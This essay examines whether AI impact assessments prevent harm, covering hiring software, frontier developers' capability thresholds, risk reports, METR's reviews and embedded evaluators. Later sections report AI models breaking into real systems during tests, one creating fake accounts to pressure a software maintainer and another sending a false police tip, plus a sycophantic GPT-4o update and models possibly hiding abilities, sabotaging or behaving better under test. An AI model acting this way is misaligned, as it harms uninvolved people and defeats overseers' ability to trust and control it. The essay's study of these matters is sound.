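| Ahlawat and colleagues | Academics and a non-profit | – | Ethics staff's accounts | – | – |

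One question in the Stanford survey came closest to measuring whether the review changed projects. 73% of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. Less criticism benefits the researchers, but they could achieve it by describing a project more carefully without making it any safer.

Most research in this field isn't designed to measure harm. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why an engineer didn't fix a problem, but an engineer who thinks an assessment prevented a harm can't know what would have happened without it.

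The review excluded research that didn't involve people working in industry, so it would have left out an experiment that only tested products. Even so, two experiments in more than six years is very few for a practice that several governments have written into law. Assessments may prevent a lot of harm that nobody counts, or they may mostly produce documents, and the existing studies don't show which.

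### Lessons from environmental and privacy assessments

Environmental impact assessments in the US have a longer record than AI assessments. Their clearest effect was to delay projects, since lawsuits over inadequate impact statements often halted them. These halts are stronger evidence than interviews about whether an assessment influenced decisions, because anyone can check whether construction stopped.

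But a delay doesn't necessarily reduce the damage, because the agency can still choose the more harmful option afterwards. An assessment can also miss the main harm entirely, as the Corpus Christi highway assessment did.

Little of this effect is likely to carry over to a company's confidential assessment of an AI product, because opponents have nothing to challenge in court. Stanford's review involves no court either, but it is closer to the environmental model because researchers had to answer the reviewers to get their funding. A company could get a similar effect by withholding computing power or new staff from a project until the team has dealt with the reviewers' objections.

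Privacy assessment is a closer comparison, since it often covers the same products. Privacy law seems to have changed what developers pay attention to. Deng and colleagues found four studies that compared how practitioners rank different concerns, and privacy came first in all of them. Practitioners in Europe often said they knew about these issues because of the GDPR. In the Open Loop trial, companies that had already done data protection assessments were particularly confident about choosing mitigations, though the trial didn't test whether their mitigations were better.

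The effect on products is less clear. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Ari Waldman's argument that technology companies limit their privacy staff's contact with product design and produce extensive documentation instead. Judges may then come to accept the documents as proof that a company has obeyed the law. Waldman's argument doesn't include an estimate of how many people privacy assessments have protected.

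His warning probably applies to AI too. Developers will be the first to decide what the AI Act means by an "acceptable" remaining risk. If regulators treat a complete set of forms as sufficient, companies will have little reason to do more. The more encouraging result, that privacy became a priority, may depend on a law with real penalties, so it is weaker evidence for voluntary assessments.

Neither comparison gives a figure for harm prevented that would apply to hiring software. Software companies release many similar products and updates, so researchers could try to produce one by comparing those that had an assessment with those that didn't. This is an advantage over roads, because a government builds a particular road only once and nobody can see how it would have turned out without an assessment.

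### How could a study measure the effect on harm?

Suppose several makers of hiring software join an experiment. Researchers randomly choose half of the products to get a full assessment before release. The other half get one a year later, and all the products still go through whatever checks the law requires. The choice must be random because companies would otherwise assess their riskiest products first, and those products might do more harm than the rest even if the assessments helped.

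The researchers should choose their main measure in advance. A good one would be how often the software rejects suitable candidates from a particular group, such as people who stammer. To estimate this, they could have an experienced recruiter interview a random sample of rejected candidates. The recruiter shouldn't know the candidates' scores or whether the software had an impact assessment.

Counting complaints would be easier but misleading. If an assessment led a company to give candidates a simple way to complain, the company would receive more complaints even if its software had improved.

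The study should also record which harms each team listed, what it changed and whether the assessment delayed the release. If products with assessments were no better than those without, these records would show whether the teams had missed the harm, failed to act on it or chosen a fix that didn't work. Products that a company drops should stay in the results, since dropping a harmful product may be the most useful thing an assessment achieves.

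The results should also include the time an assessment takes, which companies in the Open Loop trial most often estimated at between 5 and 50 hours. Delaying hiring software can also hurt candidates if the software would have treated them better than the recruiters it replaces.

An experiment like this would need many products. Suppose 20% of products without an assessment have a serious flaw at release, and an assessment halves that to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the audio-streaming company had randomly divided its 107 systems into two groups, the chance would have been only about 30%. Researchers could probably use fewer products if they measured each product's rate of wrongful rejections instead of just recording whether it has a serious flaw.

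With enough products, the researchers could add a third group to test the effect of the review team's authority. For some products, reviewers would only give advice, while others couldn't go on sale without their approval. If advice made no difference and required approval did, companies would know to put less effort into improving their forms and more into deciding who can stop a release. The interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues suggest this result is quite likely.

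Engineers also talk to each other, so one who hears about the problem with long silences may fix it in a product that hasn't had an assessment yet. This is good for candidates but makes the assessments look less effective than they are. Researchers could assign whole companies to each group instead of single products, but they would need many more companies.

Someone independent should run the experiment, publish the plan beforehand and have a contractual right to publish the results whatever they are. Companies may refuse, because rejected candidates could use the findings against them in court.

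The EU's rules allow a cheaper but weaker study. Researchers could measure wrongful rejections by hiring software before and after December 2027, when the high-risk requirements start to apply, and compare the change with that in a country without such rules. But the AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight, among others, start on the same day, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of any improvement came from assessing risks. Companies can also keep selling older products unchanged, so any effect would appear slowly.

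Both methods depend on harms that happen often enough to count, so they would be of little use for a catastrophe that a frontier model might cause at most once.

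## How do developers of frontier models assess them, and how well?

A list of intended uses works for the interview company, which sells its software for a single purpose, but not for the supplier of the language model, whose customers keep finding uses the developer never thought of. Such a list would also leave out deliberate misuse.

Frontier developers start by picking a few possible catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and working out what abilities a model would need to make each one much more likely. They call that level of ability a capability threshold. One threshold might be the ability to guide someone with a basic scientific education through producing a known pathogen.

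The developer then tests the model. If it falls well short of the threshold, the developer can justify release simply on the grounds that the model can't give anyone much help in causing the catastrophe. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to justify release by pointing to safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking those requests, and protecting the model's weights from theft. The developer sets out its argument in a report.

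The thresholds make assessment manageable, but they cover only catastrophes, so harms such as unfair scoring of job candidates still require an ordinary impact assessment.

By 2023, hardly anyone in the field objected to assessing models before release. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and other researchers asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before deploying a model. The researchers had approached people who already worked on such questions, so the agreement isn't surprising. The experts didn't have to say how good an assessment must be or what a company should do if the results are worrying, and most arguments since then have been about those two questions.

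### What can a test rule out?

Proving that a model can do something is much easier than proving that it can't. Suppose a model can help with a difficult laboratory step, but only if the tester asks in the right way, which happens in one attempt out of ten. A team that makes 20 attempts has a 12% chance (0.9<sup>20</sup>) of failing every time. After release, customers will make millions of attempts. Testers therefore need skill and time, and preferably a version of the model without its trained refusals, since refusals hide what the model can do.

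Tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had tried could complete. Without more hard tasks, METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the general trend in AI progress. That judgement was reasonable, but reasoning from the trend will fail for the first model that departs from it.

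Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is even harder to test for. Suppose a model sabotages its work once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing the sabotage, while a company that gives the model 100 million tasks should expect about 100 acts of sabotage. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

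### The written risk report

Anthropic published a trial version of such a report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

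The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, which in simplified form are:

- The models probably aren't hiding strong abilities.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will cause little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
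- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations will cause little harm.
- If known or situational misalignment does threaten a catastrophe, monitoring and other barriers will probably prevent it.
- The barriers are somewhat likely to work even against misalignment of the pervasive kind.
- Anthropic has considered the right threats.
- There is little risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model.

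Laying the argument out like this lets a reviewer attack one claim at a time, but the claims aren't independent. A model that hides strong abilities might also hide its misalignment and get past the monitoring, so if the first claim is false, several of the others become doubtful.

Developers state their conclusions in words that commit them to little. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card it published with Mythos 5. The summary had described alignment risk as "low", while the body of the card had "very low". In its risk report two months later, Anthropic rated misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in February, but noted that the evidence could still support the old rating. Without a number, or at least a definition that an outsider could apply, nobody can tell how much the risk rose.

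In one part of the report, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment. This is an easy way to find mistakes, but a model can't provide independent evidence that it is trustworthy.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the biology threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns help with known kinds of weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic was already treating that earlier model as having reached the lower threshold in September, so only the higher one was still in question.

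Nobody can directly test whether a model could help someone develop a new weapon, because that would mean having someone develop one. Testers rely on substitutes, such as questions that need expert knowledge, plans that biologists grade, and trials in which people do harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of those who had help from AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but so few people finished in either group that the trial reveals little about what a much stronger model could do for a trained biologist, who matters more for novel weapons. In a reply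 reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company saw "concerning results" in trials of this kind and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, and released it. Models of this class come in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version describes Fable as the form for general use, with additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos as the same model with a different level of safeguards. If Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, it would have had to show that its safeguards could stop a capable and determined team, because it could no longer have argued that the model was too weak to help with a novel weapon.

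Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reads these documents closely, agreed with the verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A developer can partly address this by treating a model as over the threshold once tests no longer show that it is clearly below. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. Such safeguards also hinder biologists doing legitimate work, and stricter safeguards hinder them more.

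The threshold had also changed recently. The August risk report lists new versions of the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The new versions may well be better, but anyone who compares the November verdict with one from the spring first has to check that both refer to the same threshold.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU's model report

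The other leading developers use much the same method under different names. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has "High" and "Critical" levels, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "critical capability levels". The EU's Code of Practice leaves companies to define their own levels for the four risks it names.

| | Catastrophic risks covered | What a model needs at the threshold | Testing by outsiders |
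|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards, and an argument in the risk report | "As appropriate" |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Safeguards before release and, at the Critical level, during development too | "When available and feasible" |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | A written safety case before release | "As appropriate" |
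| EU Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control over AI | Safeguards that make the risk acceptable | Required, with exceptions |

The last column comes from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which quotes the three companies' documents. A company that promises to invite outsiders only "as appropriate" can hardly break that promise. The EU code is firmer. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law.

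OpenAI's staff write one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. This is the "advice only" arrangement in the earlier table on authority, although a board committee supervises it. Google DeepMind sets alarm levels somewhat below the critical ones, so that a test should give a warning while there is still time to prepare. If the gap between the two levels is too small, a model could pass both between one round of testing and the next.

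Signatories of the EU code send the AI Office a model report that describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must also describe foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This is a good requirement because it makes the company write down what would change its conclusion before it has any commercial reason to defend it. The public sees less of this report than of Anthropic's, but the AI Office can ask questions and impose penalties.

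### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while finding its arguments inadequate. The first clear example concerned the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research as very low, partly because of a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion without other evidence. It agreed because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

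The October review of the August report followed the same pattern for misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

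This criticism is serious because reassurance based on the models' limited abilities lasts only until they improve, and Anthropic releases a stronger model every few months. A good argument based on safeguards could still apply to the next model. METR's agreement is therefore best read as applying only to the models of July 2026.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to redact their text or block its publication but did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

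METR had far more access for its next two publications, which came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An early warning is meant to leave time to prepare, so a company that recognises it months late loses some of that time.

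The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

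### Evaluators inside the company

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested models through the same kind of access that customers have. Such tests can show what a model does, but not whether the developer monitors its own AI agents properly or whether anyone reads the alerts. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues point to precedents for this arrangement in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

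In a small first trial in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. Around the same time, METR carried out a broader exercise on the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that a similar stress test at OpenAI had found several new vulnerabilities. The Anthropic trial is decent evidence that outside testers add something, though we can't infer much from it about how good the monitoring had been.

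In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to permanent embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access too. Anthropic began the following month with six people from METR (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that it can't veto what they publish. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

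OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

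| | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Continuous |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group | The same as staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Publication | No veto | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | A detailed report at least every three months |
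| Redaction | Narrow | Confidential information | Narrow, and evaluators state whether it affects their conclusions |

Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups and the value of the projects, but argued that none of it amounted to the access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different promise, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where companies agreed to work with external evaluators. By 4 December, Apollo itself was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether the safeguards would detect this, according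 to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

Apollo was able to complain because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. The clause granting that right may turn out to be the most important in such contracts. Evaluators who can publish only their findings may have to report that they found no evidence of subversion, without adding that they weren't allowed to look where it was most likely to be.

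*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. The objection about authority is correct, at least while the arrangement is voluntary. The objection about closeness has some force, but METR has criticised Anthropic in its published reviews more harshly than friends normally would in public.

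Funding creates a similar problem, because Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges there that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

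Better access won't solve everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the tests. Unlike an accountant inside a bank, who can compare the books with accounting rules, METR's staff have to work out the rules as they go.

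### The flattering model of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. It also endorsed people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which is dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the new version did well in automated tests and that a trial with a small share of users suggested people liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the new version because the other results were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future launches even when the measurements looked good.

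The catastrophe thresholds would not have helped, because they don't cover flattery. OpenAI had people who could spot the problem, but it had no way to give weight to a judgement that nobody had turned into a score. The trial on users made matters worse, because people tend to rate flattery highly.

### When the tests reached real websites

Testers checked whether a model could break into computers by letting it try, normally on a practice network with the model's safeguards switched off. It emerged in 2026 that some of these tests had reached real systems.

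Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live.

Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July after searching about 141,000 test records. That search had missed some of the relevant records, and the company found the fourth case, which had happened in January, while collecting material for METR in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The wider search found no other case as serious.

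The UK's AI Security Institute had a worse incident because it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did in tests at the time. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. In one, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted.

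In OpenAI's case, the models did cause damage. During internal testing, they got around restrictions on internet access and compromised systems that Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, uses to run its service. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly, and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

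Anthropic later reported smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reported that in one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam but said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to find and report it.

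The companies' explanations have shifted. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed its incidents to the configuration error and not to misaligned goals. It later withdrew from that position, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their training to work on safety.

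The configuration error is a partial excuse, since a person who has been told that a network is fake might also attack it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the AI Security Institute tested this excuse by replaying the scenario from its own incident and telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, uninvolved person. The model attacked just as often, even though it frequently answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

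These incidents expose a weakness in the assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI had thought hard about what a model might do after release but much less about what it might do during the test, even though a capable model is least restrained when it is tested with the safeguards off. Using the interview company's form would have revealed this gap, because it covers every use of a system, including internal cybersecurity trials.

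### How much can the failures tell us?

A failure can refute a specific claim. After July 2026, nobody could maintain that the leading developers reliably kept their models inside the test environment. Estimating a failure rate from a list of failures is much harder, and neither of the available figures applies to ordinary use. One is four serious cases in 481 million records, most of which came from settings where the model had no internet connection and so no opportunity to cause such a case. The other is nine failures in 43 runs of a single exercise, with the internet on and the safeguards off.

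The public record also shows more of the assessments that fail than of those that work. Failures come to light when users complain or an outside company finds an intruder in its network. When an assessment catches a problem, engineers retrain the model before release, and there is no incident to report. Someone who judged frontier developers only by published incidents would probably underrate their assessments.

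Assessments have visibly succeeded in changing a few releases. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Amodei counts the delay in its wider release among the decisions that cost the company money. But companies choose which of these cases to publicise, and a delay can have other causes, such as a shortage of computing power.

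Embedded evaluators could make the record less one-sided by publishing, every three months, how many models or features a company had changed, delayed or dropped after a review, and how many it had released over a reviewer's objection. Publishing these numbers would not reveal trade secrets or help anyone build a weapon.

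## Can a company hold itself to account through its own assessment?

The case for letting a developer assess its own AI rests on four premises:

1. The developer knows the system best.
2. It can act earliest.
3. It has reason to avoid harm.
4. It will act on what it finds.

If all four were true, outside scrutiny would add little except cost and delay.

### Does the developer know best?

The developer knows the system best. In Selbst's example, a court examining a hiring model that disadvantages one group would need to find out why the developer trained it to predict performance reviews and not, say, how long people stay in the job, whether anyone tested alternatives, and whether better training data was available and, if so, cost too much. An outsider who tests the finished product may discover that it treats people unequally, but only the people who built it can explain which choices led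 to that and why they made them.

A company can understand its system without knowing whom it hurts. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, give the example of a toxin. A chemist knows how it moves through groundwater, a clinician knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist knows how exposed children learn. Connecting a measurement of the toxin to the harm it causes takes all three, and a software company rarely employs the equivalent of all three. Selbst adds that companies have no special skill in working out which communities a product will affect or in consulting them.

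Outsiders can also discover things about the system that its developer missed or kept quiet. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), a later paper by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, describes German journalists who tested software that scored job candidates' personalities from video. Without inside access, they found that putting a bookcase in the background changed the scores significantly.

### Does it have reason to avoid harm?

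Only the developer can change a prototype, so it can act earliest, but whether it wants to depends largely on who pays for the harm. Suppose the interview company would have to spend £50,000 to make its software work for candidates who stammer. If it does nothing, these candidates will lose £400,000 in wages, and there is a 5% chance that they will find out, sue and win £200,000. The company's expected cost of doing nothing is therefore £10,000, so leaving the flaw in place saves it £40,000 on average.

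A company's reputation can change this calculation. Selbst cites research finding that American trucking firms with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to do more for the environment than the law required. In highly competitive industries with little regulation, social pressure had little effect. Other research found that technology companies took data security more seriously than customers' privacy, because a security failure had a clearer effect on profits. The premise therefore holds best for harms that also hurt the company. It is less reliable for a catastrophe than one might expect, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does.

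### Will it act on what it finds?

This premise has less support than the others. At the audio-streaming company, for example, teams that had found problems often lacked the time or engineers to fix them. A case from local government suggests what does get an organisation to act.

In July 2023, the city council of San José, California, told its staff to test whether object-recognition software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city drove a vehicle with cameras through one district, and companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe the assessment that their group at Data & Society ran with the city's privacy office. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to penalise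 homeless people instead of helping them find housing.

*The Guardian* ran a front-page story about the pilot while the assessment was under way. After a public outcry, the city dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from the project and focused on road safety.

Young and Kneese conclude that fear of a public outcry or a lawsuit will often make an organisation change course when a written record of residents' worries would not. Their case supports the point about public outcry, but the assessment wasn't finished, so the case doesn't prove that the city would have ignored it. The residents had also named road safety as a priority during the assessment, so the city had something to turn to. The account mentions no lawsuit, so the point about lawsuits needs other evidence, such as the interviews in which ethics staff named the law as their most effective argument.

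Companies also respond to publicity. Metcalf and colleagues cite the Gender Shades project, in which Joy Buolamwini showed that face recognition software from major companies was least accurate for women with dark skin. In a follow-up a year later, the products she had tested were significantly less biased than comparable products she hadn't. In August 2026, a month after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California for a stronger version of SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might want to prevent a catastrophe but might also benefit from hindering its competitors.

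### How companies reshape an open-ended duty

A legal duty to assess may not solve the problem of motive, because Selbst argues that companies will reshape the duty. Lawmakers don't know enough to write detailed instructions for every product, so they have to leave it fairly open. The company's own staff then decide what it means in practice, and their job is to keep the company profitable and out of court.

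Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to discrimination law. They set up personnel offices and training courses, and talked more about diversity, which had a business case, than about discrimination. Judges came to treat these measures as evidence of compliance, even where workplaces were still unequal. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations subject to a law end up defining what it requires, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. At the interview company, the legal department might turn a duty to assess "risks to candidates" into a form about the risk of being sued by candidates.

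The same thing can happen when a company writes the rule itself. OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them, although the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report released with the model. It may well have meant the narrower reading all along, but a company can't expect outsiders to take its word for that when it explains the rule on the day it needs that reading.

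Selbst nevertheless wants the law to require assessments. He expects them to improve products only at companies "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance", but thinks the records are worth having whatever a company's motives. There are several reasons:

- Regulators can learn from the records which design choices cause which harms, and write better rules later. Once enough companies have reported on similar products, further reports add little, so it isn't a disaster if some refuse to cooperate.
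- Records make lawsuits possible. A court can't decide whether an employer should have used a fairer model if nobody wrote down which models were available.
- Companies copy each other and hire people with similar training, so a few careful ones may raise standards across the industry.

The argument about lawsuits is the strongest. The argument about learning depends on honest records, because a regulator learns no more from twenty vague reports than from one. Companies with the least to hide will probably write the most frankly, so regulators may learn most about the least worrying products. Companies can also copy each other's bad habits, as Selbst acknowledges. He notes that another scholar saw privacy professionals at conferences sharing methods for superficial compliance. He also concedes that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, in which case passing a weak law would be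 a mistake.

### An impact is what the assessor counts

Metcalf and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if the company were sincere. They argue that the people involved in an assessment agree on what to measure as impacts, rather than discovering them, so an assessment can be complete by its own standards and still miss harm that people suffer.

Metcalf and colleagues' most disturbing example is Facebook's human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, which the consulting firm BSR carried out in 2018. Critics accused the platform of playing a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants followed the standard method and listed impacts on rights such as security and privacy. One impact on security was that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. Metcalf and colleagues credit the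 report, together with public pressure, with Facebook's removal of accounts linked to the Myanmar military, but they say it didn't mention the refugee crisis.

Existing measures also influence what companies look for. Researchers have developed many ways to compare error rates between the groups that US employment discrimination law protects, partly because companies want to limit their liability. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish independent audits of automated hiring tools, with fairness measures for race and gender. The interview software could do well on all these measures and still cut off every candidate who stammers.

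Laws about catastrophes have the same weakness. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply to the break-in by OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards its narrower scope as a mistake.

Metcalf and colleagues accept that every assessment has to count something, and that a company can't compare two versions of its software from personal accounts. They want measures that are as close as possible to the harm, and people with the authority to say when the measures aren't close enough.

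### Why there has to be a forum

Suppose someone asks the interview company how it knows that its assessment covers all the serious harms. It can answer only that the assessment didn't find any others. Metcalf and colleagues call this circular reasoning the "assessor's regress". More assessment by the same people can't fix it, so somebody else has to judge whether the company has looked hard enough. This is why Metcalf and colleagues insist on an accountability forum, a body to which the assessor must explain itself and which can demand changes.

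A company can't hold itself to account in the strict sense. A review team that can question the product team and veto a release comes close, but it still depends on the company for its members' salaries and its definition of harm.

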